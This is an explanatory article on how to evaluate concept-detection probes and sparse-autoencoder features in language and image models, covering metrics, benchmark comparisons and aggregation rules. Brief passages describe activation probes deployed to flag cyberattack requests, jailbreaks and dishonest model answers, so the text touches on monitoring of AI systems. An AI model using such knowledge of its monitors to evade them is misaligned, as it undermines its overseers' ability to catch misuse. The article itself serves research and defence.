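# How to evaluate concept detection probes in neural networks

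## What is a concept detector, and what does an evaluation test?

A concept detector uses a neural network's internal activity to determine whether a given concept is present in the network's input. The concept can be an object in a photograph, such as a dog, or a property of a text, such as sarcasm or a request for help with a cyberattack. The detector leaves the network unchanged and works on numbers that the network computes before it reaches its output. Researchers build these detectors to find out what networks represent, and companies build them to screen what people send to language models.

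### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many image models similarly work on small square patches of a picture. The model turns each token or patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which rewrites every vector. The vector for one token after one layer is the token's activation at that layer, and it usually holds several thousand numbers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) notes as background that some language models have 30 layers or fewer and others 80 or more. In a model with 40 layers, a text of 200 tokens yields 8,000 activations, which a detector has to reduce to a single yes or no.

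Layers also mix information between tokens. In most current language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can carry information about the whole text. Early layers tend to capture low-level features of the input, while middle and late layers tend to capture more abstract ones.

Most detectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. A concept vector is a direction taken to represent a concept. One simple way to compute it is to subtract the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it. Another is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that separates the two groups while the network stays fixed, and use its learned weights as the vector.

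The concept score of an activation $z$ is then its dot product with the concept vector $v$:

$$s(z) = z \cdot v = z_1v_1 + z_2v_2 + \dots + z_dv_d$$

If $v$ has length 1, the score measures how far the activation extends in the concept's direction. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition but first subtracts the average training activation, so a score of zero means the activation is about average in this direction.

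### One detector, step by step

Take the concept "dog" and the text "Our beagle slept all day", and suppose each word is one token. To keep the arithmetic short, let activations have three numbers instead of thousands, and let the concept vector be (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the activation for "beagle" at the chosen layer is (3, 1, 1), its score is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If the activation for "day" is (0.5, 2, 0.5), its score is 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.7. The large middle number adds nothing, because the concept vector has a zero in that place. With invented values for the other words, the scores are:

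| Token | Our | beagle | slept | all | day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The next step, aggregation, turns the token scores into one value for the text. Here, taking the maximum gives 2.6. The last step compares this value with a threshold. If the threshold is 1.5, the detector outputs yes.

If the aggregation rule had been the mean, the same scores would have given a value of 0.9, and if it had been the last token's score, 0.7. Both are below the threshold of 1.5, so the detector would have answered no. Using 1.5 for every rule is a bit unfair, because 0.9 might be high for a mean and a sensible designer would choose a separate threshold for each rule. A threshold is meaningful only together with the layer, vector and aggregation rule it is used with.

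### What an evaluation has to fix

Anyone who reports a detector's score has made seven choices, deliberately or by default: the labelled data, the layer, the extraction technique (how to obtain the concept vector), the aggregation rule, the threshold, the baseline and the metric. Agarwal (2026) argues in *PoolBench* that published work often changes several of these at once, so nobody can tell which change produced the gain. *PoolBench* varies the aggregation rule while keeping the data, the extraction technique and each model's layer fixed.

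The negatives in the labelled data largely determine how hard the test is. Unless some of them contain words associated with the concept, a detector that responds only to those words will look as good as one that detects the concept. Hazenoot and colleagues used sentences from company reports and news in which experts had marked environmental, social or governance content. Some of the sentences match a keyword for the topic but are not about it; for example, "green" may describe a traffic light. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, had a language model write their texts, and their test set includes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

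Studies choose layers differently. Goldberg and colleagues pick a layer separately for each concept, based on the layer's score on validation data (labelled examples kept apart from both training and test data). Agarwal picks one layer per model. The linear probe of Hazenoot and colleagues combines every layer but the earliest. The aggregation method can also be unclear. Wu and colleagues report taking the maximum over tokens when they describe their method but the mean when they describe their results, so a reader who wants to reproduce the numbers would have to check the code.

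The threshold should come from data other than the test set, though how much this matters depends on the metric. Hazenoot and colleagues found that, for 24 detectors that used concept vectors, picking the most accurate threshold on the test labels instead of on validation data raised accuracy by only 0.013 on average. For F1, a metric defined below, the average gain was 0.021, but one detector gained 0.252, which is enough to make a poor detector look respectable.

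A baseline is a method the detector has to beat, and it can be very simple. On the governance sentences, a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs reached an accuracy of 0.856, and the best linear probe on a language model's activations reached 0.864. Because the word counts did almost as well, the probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence that the activations hold something valuable about governance than it would be without that comparison. On the environmental sentences the gap was wider, with 0.951 for the probe and 0.883 for the word counts. The other common baseline is prompting, in which researchers put the question to a language model in words and use its answer as the decision. Goldberg and colleagues asked whether the concept was present in the input and counted "Yes" as a detection.

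### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Suppose the dog detector runs on 100 texts, and 20 of them mention a dog. The base rate, the share of examples that contain the concept, is then 20%. A confusion matrix sorts the results:

| | Detector outputs yes | Detector outputs no |
|---|---|---|
| Dog present (20 texts) | 15 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| Dog absent (80 texts) | 10 false positives | 70 true negatives |

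Precision is the share of yes outputs that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of dog texts that the detector finds: 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average is, so a detector that answers yes to everything cannot get a high F1 from recall alone. An "F1 point" is a difference of 0.01 in F1.

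Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is 0.85 here, only slightly better than the 0.80 a detector would get by always outputting no. F1 ignores true negatives, so a detector can't score well on it that way, though F1 also depends on the base rate. For a filter on live traffic, the false positive rate is often more informative. Here the detector raises a false alarm on 10 of the 80 dog-free texts, a false positive rate of 12.5%. It misses 5 of the 20 texts about dogs, a false negative rate of 25%.

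All of these numbers are calculated at a single threshold, while AUROC is calculated without one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two dog texts score 2.6 and 1.1, and three other texts score 1.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The dog text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a dog text and another text, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

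AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks examples, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still make poor decisions. For their prompting baselines, Hazenoot and colleagues asked two language models, Google's Gemma-4-31B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whether sentences had environmental content, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.973 for Gemma and 0.969 for Llama, but the accuracies were 0.930 and 0.864. Since both models ranked the sentences about equally well, the difference in accuracy most likely comes from the threshold, which was set where "yes" and "no" are equally probable and seems to have suited Gemma better.

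### Whether and where

Detection means determining whether a concept is anywhere in the input, while localisation means finding which tokens or which part of the image contain it. Detection needs one label per text or image, but localisation needs a label for each token or pixel. Token labels are scarce, so Goldberg and colleagues took online comments that already had emotion labels and had a language model surround them with neutral sentences, so that the position of the emotional part was known.

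A detector that correctly reports whether an image contains a concept may still be poor at locating it. In one of their examples, a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the scores for "person" are fairly high around the dog, although the picture contains no person, so using the scores as a map would be misleading. Patches that do belong to a concept also often score too low. In photographs with labelled materials, even at the best layer, only about 40% of these patches scored higher than 98% of unrelated patches. A detector that takes the maximum score can still recognise that the concept is present, because it needs only one high-scoring patch, but a map using that threshold would miss the other 60%.

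On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the group's best detector reached an F1 of 0.83 with concept vectors from one model. When the group used the same kind of vector to map where each concept appeared in an image, F1 against human-drawn outlines ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 across nine mapping methods. These scores are not directly comparable, because the first counts images and the others count image regions. Readers therefore need to know which kind of F1 a paper reports.

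### Origins

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the word "probe" for linear classifiers trained on the layers of a finished network. The paper compares probes to thermometers, which measure the temperature at many places without changing it. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Probes measure how easily a linear classifier can extract information from a layer. This ease grows with depth, even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one.

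*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treated each unit of an image network as a possible concept detector, without training a classifier. For every unit, it marked the places where the activation was in that unit's top 0.5% and compared them with outlines that people had drawn of 1,197 visual concepts. The score was intersection over union, which is the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers. This is a lenient test of localisation, because a unit needed a score of only 0.04 to count as a detector. Other cut-offs changed the counts but not the order of the networks. Randomly rotating the space of activations reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%, even though a rotated layer supports exactly the same classifications.

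*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) replaced single units with directions, called concept activation vectors. A user collects a few dozen pictures of, say, striped things, trains a linear classifier to tell their activations from those of random pictures, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The paper's test, TCAV, measures how the concept affects the network's output. It computes the share of zebra images for which a small push of the activations toward "striped" would raise the zebra output. Kim and colleagues also noticed that a random set of pictures yields a vector too, a problem that recurs in later work. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times against different random pictures, and rejected concepts whose results were inconsistent.

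All this work required someone to choose a concept and find examples of it. With language models, the aim has widened to open-vocabulary detection, which covers any concept that can be described in words. Wu and colleagues start from 500 written descriptions and use a language model to generate the examples. The descriptions come from a list of features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without labels to represent activations using a few active features out of many. Some recent methods don't use a list. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes a comparison with Oracle Lens, a method in which a second model receives an activation and generates a phrase that describes it. An evaluation then has to judge whether a free-form phrase names the right concept, which is less clear-cut than scoring yes-or-no answers.

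### A cheap classifier or a claim about the network

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews probing as a method for analysing language models and discusses its shortcomings. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) notes that probes have since gone from an analysis tool to a deployment tool. The two uses call for different tests, and a good result on one test is little evidence of a good result on the other.

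Probes are attractive for deployment because they add little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the monitored model is already answering users, so its activations are available and only the small probe has to run in addition. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes of this kind at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results informed the probes that now run in Gemini. They scored each probe by a weighted sum of its false positive and false negative rates, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. All their test sets differed in kind from the training data, for example by having longer inputs or new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). This is the right sort of test for a filter, and so is Khatri's, which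 checked whether a probe's classifications change when the same model runs with another batch size or number format. On prompts, 0.076% of them changed.

A detector can score well even if its concept vector doesn't represent the concept. If most dog photographs in a test set were taken on grass, for example, a grass detector would score well as a dog detector. Researchers call this a shortcut. The detector would work as a filter until it had to find dogs indoors, and the remedy is to test it on more varied photographs. But even while the filter works, a high F1 score isn't evidence that the network represents dogs.

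Whether a large probe is a problem also depends on the probe's purpose. Kramár and colleagues tried larger, non-linear probes and trained them from many random starting points to find the best, which is sensible for a filter. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the aim of an analytic probe as measuring how easy a property is to decode. A large probe can distort that measurement because it may learn the task itself, and its high score would then reflect the probe more than the network. Even a linear probe needs a control. When Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Showing that a network has learned a concept therefore requires a comparison with an untrained network or a similar control, and showing that it uses the concept requires experiments that change the activations and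 measure the effect on the output.

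## Which way of extracting a concept vector detects best?

When labelled examples are available, the difference between the average activations on examples with and without a concept gives a vector that detects the concept about as well as any more elaborate method. Studies disagree mainly about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn their features without labels. Some find that these features detect concepts well, and others find that they add nothing to a plain linear probe. The results differ partly because the studies use labels differently, so this section first describes what each technique computes and what inputs it needs.

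### Vectors from labelled examples

Let $P$ be the activations from texts that contain the concept, $N$ the activations from texts that do not, and $\mu_P$ and $\mu_N$ the two averages. The simplest technique uses the mean of the positives as the concept vector:

$$v = \mu_P = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{z \in P} z$$

This needs no negatives, but it has a weakness. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, points out that activations share a large common offset from zero, so any two of them point in similar directions. The mean of the positives therefore mostly describes what all text has in common. Subtracting the average activation of ordinary text removes the offset, and the result is a difference in means with ordinary text as the negatives:

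$$v = \mu_P - \mu_N$$

A linear probe also needs both groups. It finds $v$ by minimising a classification loss over the training activations,

$$-\sum_{z}\big[\,y\log\sigma(z\cdot v)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(z\cdot v))\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a score into a probability.

Difference in means and a trained probe give different vectors when activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. Suppose a concept raises two of an activation's numbers by 2 each, and the numbers are otherwise independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Difference in means weights the two equally and has an AUROC of about 0.71. A probe with enough data puts nearly all its weight on the first number and reaches about 0.93. With little data, the probe may estimate the standard deviations badly, and difference in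 means can be the safer choice because it has nothing to tune.

Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which Wu and colleagues introduced together with the AxBench benchmark, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer the model's output toward it. The concept score is $s(z) = \max(0, z\cdot v)$. During training, the method takes the average $\bar{s}$ of the $k$ highest scores in a text and adds $\bar{s}\,v$ to every activation. It then adjusts $v$ to minimise

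$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda \sum_{i \,\notin\, \text{top } k} s(z_i)$$

Here $x$ is an instruction, $y_t$ are the tokens of a response that contains the concept, and $P$ is the model's probability after the addition. The first term rewards a vector that makes such responses more likely. The second term pushes the scores of all other tokens toward zero, which should help detection.

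### Vectors that need fewer labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Wu and colleagues applied it to the positives:

$$v=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\sum_{z\in P}\big((z-\mu_P)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Subtracting $\mu_P$ is a problem because it removes whatever all the positives have in common, which should include the concept. It leaves the differences among the positives, for example in subject or style. Wu and colleagues also tried using positives and negatives together and found no significant difference.

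Linear artificial tomography (LAT) pairs activations at random, scales each difference $z_i - z_j$ to length 1, and uses PCA to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Pairs with one positive and one negative carry information about the concept, but if the texts differ more in some other respect, the direction will reflect that instead. Neither PCA nor LAT uses labels to fit the direction, though both still require collecting texts that contain the concept.

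Clustering can start without a concept in mind. The k-means algorithm places $k$ centres among unlabelled activations so as to minimise

$$\sum_z \min_j \|z - c_j\|^2$$

and each centre $c_j$, called a centroid, is then a candidate concept vector. Someone must work out afterwards which centroid, if any, corresponds to "dog".

SAEs leave the same job for later. An encoder turns an activation $z$ into thousands of feature values $f$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

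$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\phi$ sets low values to zero. Training minimises the squared error $\|z-\hat{z}\|^2$, and either a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active features small. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a candidate concept vector, and the value of the matching feature is the concept score.

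### The AxBench comparison

AxBench tests all of these techniques except the mean of positives and k-means. It uses 500 concepts at each of layers 10 and 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of the larger Gemma-2-9B. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of them positive. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote each positive by answering an ordinary instruction while working in the concept. The negatives are the Gemma model's answers to other instructions, and they are the same for every concept. The training data cost less than a cent per concept.

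The test set has about 72 texts per concept, including hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. Different models wrote the training positives and negatives, so a technique could learn to recognise GPT-4o mini's style instead of the concept. The hard negatives guard against this because GPT-4o mini wrote them too, so its style can't distinguish them from the positives.

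The table shows the mean AUROC over 500 concepts.

| Technique | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
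| LAT | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |

Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the top three methods. ReFT-r1 has the best score at three of the four places and comes third overall only because it drops to 0.869 at layer 31, which is a reason to prefer it for work on a middle layer. Prompting (0.929) and a classifier on word counts (0.914) scored close behind the top three.

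Most concepts are rare in real text, so Wu and colleagues also compared F1 scores after adding 3,600 negatives, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. The order of the techniques changed little, but LAT and PCA fell much further behind. Wu and colleagues tuned the techniques that have settings on ten concepts that are also among the 500, which slightly favours those techniques. Difference in means, which ranked first, has no settings to tune and so did not benefit from this overlap.

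Wu and colleagues also tried to produce vectors for new concepts without labelled examples. They trained ReFT-r1 vectors for about 16,000 concepts, then finetuned a language model to generate a concept's vector from its written description. On concepts left out of that training, the generated vectors scored 0.945 at layer 20 of the 2B model, against 0.965 for vectors trained on examples. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the scores were 0.965 and 0.966. The method still requires labelled examples for the thousands of concepts used in training.

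### Two scores for the same autoencoders

The table's two SAE rows, with scores of 0.917 and 0.695, use the same trained autoencoders and differ only in which feature acts as the detector. For the lower score, Wu and colleagues used the feature whose published description supplied the concept. For the higher one, they scored every feature on the 144 training texts and kept the one with the highest AUROC.

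The gap of 0.222 is therefore mostly evidence about the descriptions. A language model wrote each description from texts that activated the feature, and GPT-4o mini then wrote the benchmark's texts from that description. If the description is wrong or too vague, those texts test for something other than what the feature detects. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions lean toward individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the low score.

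*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature of a Gemma-2-9B autoencoder that picked out places and things in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends treating a description as a hypothesis. It grades a few texts that activate the feature as weak evidence for the description, and a test on unseen positives and hard negatives as much stronger evidence.

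The 0.695 figure is therefore weak evidence about whether an autoencoder contains a good detector. The 0.917 figure is better evidence, but it is still below the 0.942 for difference in means, which used the same 144 texts.

### Do SAE features add anything to ordinary probes?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether someone who already has ordinary probing methods would gain by adding SAE probes. They gathered 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the work used Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probe is a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differ most between positive and negative training examples. The competing methods, which use the model's own activations, are logistic regression with and without PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small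 neural network. In the main experiments, every method uses only the last token.

They call their test the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they pick the ordinary method with the highest AUROC on validation data and record its AUROC on the test set. Then they add the SAE probes to the choices, pick again on validation data, and record the new test score. The gain from SAEs is

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice with SAE probes}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice without})$$

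$\Delta$ is zero if an ordinary method still scores best on validation data, and usually negative if an SAE probe scores best there by luck. This comparison therefore penalizes SAE probes for lucky validation scores, which a table of best test scores would not do.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a few meaningful features might be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Under these conditions, SAE probes had the best validation score on up to 40 datasets, but the average gain was still about zero.

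To test the effect of label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels. This also corrupted the validation data, so they did not use the quiver and instead compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average.

Kantamneni and colleagues admit that adding several SAE probes at once creates more chances for a lucky validation score, which could make the test too harsh on SAEs. But SAE probes also lost when the group compared them directly with the baselines. The group also gave SAEs an advantage by using average test scores to choose the autoencoders and the number of features.

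According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024, on one dataset and with probes that used all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the comparison depended heavily on the baseline. When both probes used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baseline 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probe could use each feature's maximum over all tokens and the baseline still used only the last one, then fell to 8.7% when the baseline learned how to weight the tokens.

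Lamsiyah and colleagues note that another positive result, from Gallifant and colleagues, also relies on a comparison with last-token baselines. They warn against attributing the whole disagreement to the choice of baseline, because the studies also differ in model, data, feature selection and classifier.

SAEs also did worse in a more recent comparison. *ObserverBench* (2026) includes an audit task that counts missed attacks as errors. It ranked the features of a Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder on one part of the data, chose how many to use on another, and scored the test set once. On inputs within the autoencoder's training length, the SAE probe reached an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.983 for a probe on the full activations.

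SAEs do look better when compared with single neurons, a weaker baseline. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2026) measured how well the values of a single neuron or SAE feature separate several classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. For four kinds of news story, the neurons of Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.366, and SAE features averaged 0.650 or 0.709 depending on the size of the autoencoder. The measure gives a 1 to any neuron or feature that is active for only one class, which favours features that are rarely active. More importantly, a probe or a difference in means combines all the neurons, so outperforming single neurons does not show that SAEs outperform a probe.

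A feature also had a real advantage over a probe in one case, on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On the contradicted sentences, one SAE feature agreed with the vote more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. This is plausible because the autoencoder was trained without the labels and could not have learned their mistakes. But over all sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

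### Why features may fall short

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) discusses two faults that would make SAE features worse detectors. One is absorption, which was already known. An SAE may have a feature for cities in the United States that doesn't activate for New York and Detroit, because those cities have their own features and using one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. A detector of American cities based on that feature would miss some of the most obvious examples.

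The other fault, hedging, occurs when an autoencoder has too few features to represent every concept separately. Suppose a child concept occurs only together with its parent concept, and the two are represented by perpendicular directions of length 1. 30% of activations contain only the parent, 10% contain both, and the autoencoder has room for a single feature. If the feature's direction is the parent direction, the expected squared error is 0.10. If it is the parent direction plus about 0.3 times the child direction, the error falls to 0.07. Training therefore favors the mixture, even though the pure parent direction describes the parent better.

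Making a sparse autoencoder larger reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Chanin and colleagues found some hedging even in their largest autoencoders, which had 65,536 features. They suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons sparse autoencoders perform worse than supervised methods, but they have not shown how much of the gap in AUROC it explains.

Better autoencoders might close the gap, but researchers would need a way to identify them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, a widely used test suite. He repeated them with different random seeds, tracked them during training and, where possible, applied them to synthetic data with known features. Scores on two measures, which test the effect of switching features off, could get worse as an autoencoder trained for longer. The most reliable measure used the 113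 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. With five features per probe, its accuracy averaged 0.800, and two single runs had to differ by about 0.008 for the difference to be trustworthy.

Even that measure had trouble distinguishing similar autoencoders. On several other measures, a different autoencoder scored best with each of the three training seeds. The differences can be small. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a new training objective lowered the AUROC of five-feature probes on 113 tasks by 0.004. The 95% interval excludes zero, but it accounts only for variation between concepts. The comparison uses one pair of autoencoders, and training a second pair might reverse the sign.

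Chanin's audit compares autoencoders with one another, so it doesn't overturn the finding that they perform worse than ordinary probes. If anything, it supports the choice of datasets used to reach that finding.

### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning suggests that a useful set of candidate vectors can be found without an autoencoder. The method goes through a stream of unlabelled activations. Each new activation joins the region of an existing exemplar if it is close enough, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a whole batch produces no new exemplars. Exemplars never move, unlike the centroids in k-means. Rumbelow found that moving centroids often led to a few huge regions that contained most of the activations. The method needs about a thousandth of the tokens used to train a comparable SAE.

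To detect a concept, Rumbelow scores a text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and a region's mean. For each AxBench concept, she keeps the region with the best AUROC on the 144 training texts. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this gives an AUROC of 0.937 on the test texts. An SAE feature chosen the same way scores 0.911, and difference in means and the linear probe both score 0.946.

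The score of 0.937 is the highest of ten test scores, one for each combination of five region sizes and two ways of representing a region. The other nine range from 0.832 to 0.930, so a user who had to choose these settings in advance might score somewhat lower.

The coarsest version has only 226 regions and still scores 0.889 on AxBench. With 500 concepts and 226 possible detectors, many concepts must share a detector, which cannot tell them apart. AxBench mostly tests whether a detector can distinguish text with the concept from ordinary text and from a few misleading uses of a word. It does not test whether the detector for one concept gives low scores to texts about another, so a rather unspecific vector can still score high.

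### When labels choose the feature

Rumbelow's method, which she calls unsupervised, forms its regions without labels, but the detector that scores 0.937 uses labels to choose a region for each concept. The SAE feature that scores 0.917 was also chosen using labels. Rumbelow's table separates techniques that use labels to build a vector, techniques that use labels to select one, and the SAE feature that comes already paired with its description.

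Selecting a feature relies less on labels than fitting a probe does, because choosing one of 16,384 features takes at most 14 bits, whereas a probe on Gemma-2-2B fits 2,304 numbers. But someone with 144 labelled texts could also use them to compute a difference in means, so the selected feature should be compared with that. The comparison is different for someone without labels, who can only choose a feature by its description and would get something closer to 0.695.

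A large search also finds patterns that are not there. Imagine 16,384 independent features that have nothing to do with the concept. On 72 positives and 72 negatives, the best of them would reach an AUROC of about 0.69 by luck, and on new texts it would fall back to 0.5. A study that chooses and scores a feature on the same data reports some of this luck as skill. How many candidates it searched, and on which data, is therefore part of the result:

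| Study | Candidates | Labelled data for the choice | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, by description | 1 feature | None | 1 |
| Wu and colleagues, with labels | 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B | 144 training texts per concept | 1 |
| Rumbelow | 5,796 regions | The same 144 texts | 1 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | About 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features | Up to 1,024 training examples per dataset | 16 or 128 |

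All of these studies choose features on training data and score them on other data, apart from the small leak in the choice of autoencoders by Kantamneni and colleagues. *SPARC* (2025) instead chooses and scores features on the same data. For each of 432 labels from the test set of Open Images, a photograph collection, it reports the lowest loss that any single feature achieves, which describes the best feature in hindsight. The paper mainly uses these losses to compare autoencoders under identical conditions, which is safer than treating them as estimates of detection on new images.

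A less visible leak can occur when researchers set a probe's options by cross-validation, as they often do. They train on four fifths of the training data, check on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been used for checking. If they have already selected features using all five parts, the check is no longer independent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by repeating the selection within each round, using only the four fifths for training. It also runs probes on 20 randomly chosen active features to gauge how much the selection contributes.

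### Training with one to ten positives

Sometimes labelled examples are scarce for only one class. A company that wants to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour in a language model may have three confirmed cases and thousands of ordinary conversations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) asked whether it is better to train on all the negative examples or on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

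One study tested probes that detect spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B. With 1 to 10 positive training examples, it trained the probes either on an equal number of negatives or on 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty. The test sets were balanced. For the five probes with the highest AUROC, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 0.093 for spam and 0.034 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain was almost zero (0.000 for spam and 0.007 for honesty).

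A little arithmetic shows why this pattern is plausible. If each number in an activation has variance $s^2$, the matching number in a difference in means has variance

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_P}+\frac{1}{n_N}\right)$$

where $n_P$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of independent positives and negatives. With five of each, this is $0.4s^2$. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about $0.2s^2$. More negatives can halve the noise but no more than that, because the uncertainty about the positives remains. With 100 positives the noise is small to begin with, so halving it matters less.

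Extra negatives should help even more when a method uses labels to select a feature. With five positives and five negatives, a feature unrelated to the concept has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking every positive above every negative, assuming no ties. Among 16,384 such features, about 65 would do so by chance. With 1,750 negatives instead of five, the chance that even one does is practically zero.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way worked best for the five strongest probes. It raised their AUROC by 0.026 and their recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 probes, tripling worked best. Performance declined at ten or twenty times the original number, probably because the probes began to learn GPT-4o mini's style. Some of the generated emails were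 also very similar to one another.

Other evidence suggests that probes can work with little data. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on as few as three positives and three negatives for ten concepts, and found that the benefit of adding examples levelled off before their maximum of 144. But Tyagi and Heimersheim tested spam, which is an easy concept for a modern language model, and kept only examples that the model itself answered correctly. When they applied their email probes to text messages, extra negatives mostly stopped helping. Compared with balanced training, extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031 with 1 to 10 positives, and lowered both with 50 to 150 positives.

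## How should token scores be combined into one decision?

The best rule depends on how much of the input the concept affects. The highest score usually works best when a concept strongly affects only a few patches, like a dog in the corner of a photograph. For a concept that runs through a whole passage, such as academic tone, an average is safer. The two main benchmarks on this question seem to disagree, mostly because they compute different things.

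### The common rules

Suppose a text has $n$ tokens with activations $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and token $i$ has the concept score $s_i = z_i \cdot v$.

| Rule | Value for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ |
| Last token | $s_n$ |
| [CLS] token | $z_{\text{cls}} \cdot v_{\text{cls}}$ |
| Random token | $s_j$, with $j$ drawn at random |
| Attention-weighted | $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i$, with $\alpha_i = e^{z_i\cdot q} / \sum_j e^{z_j\cdot q}$ |

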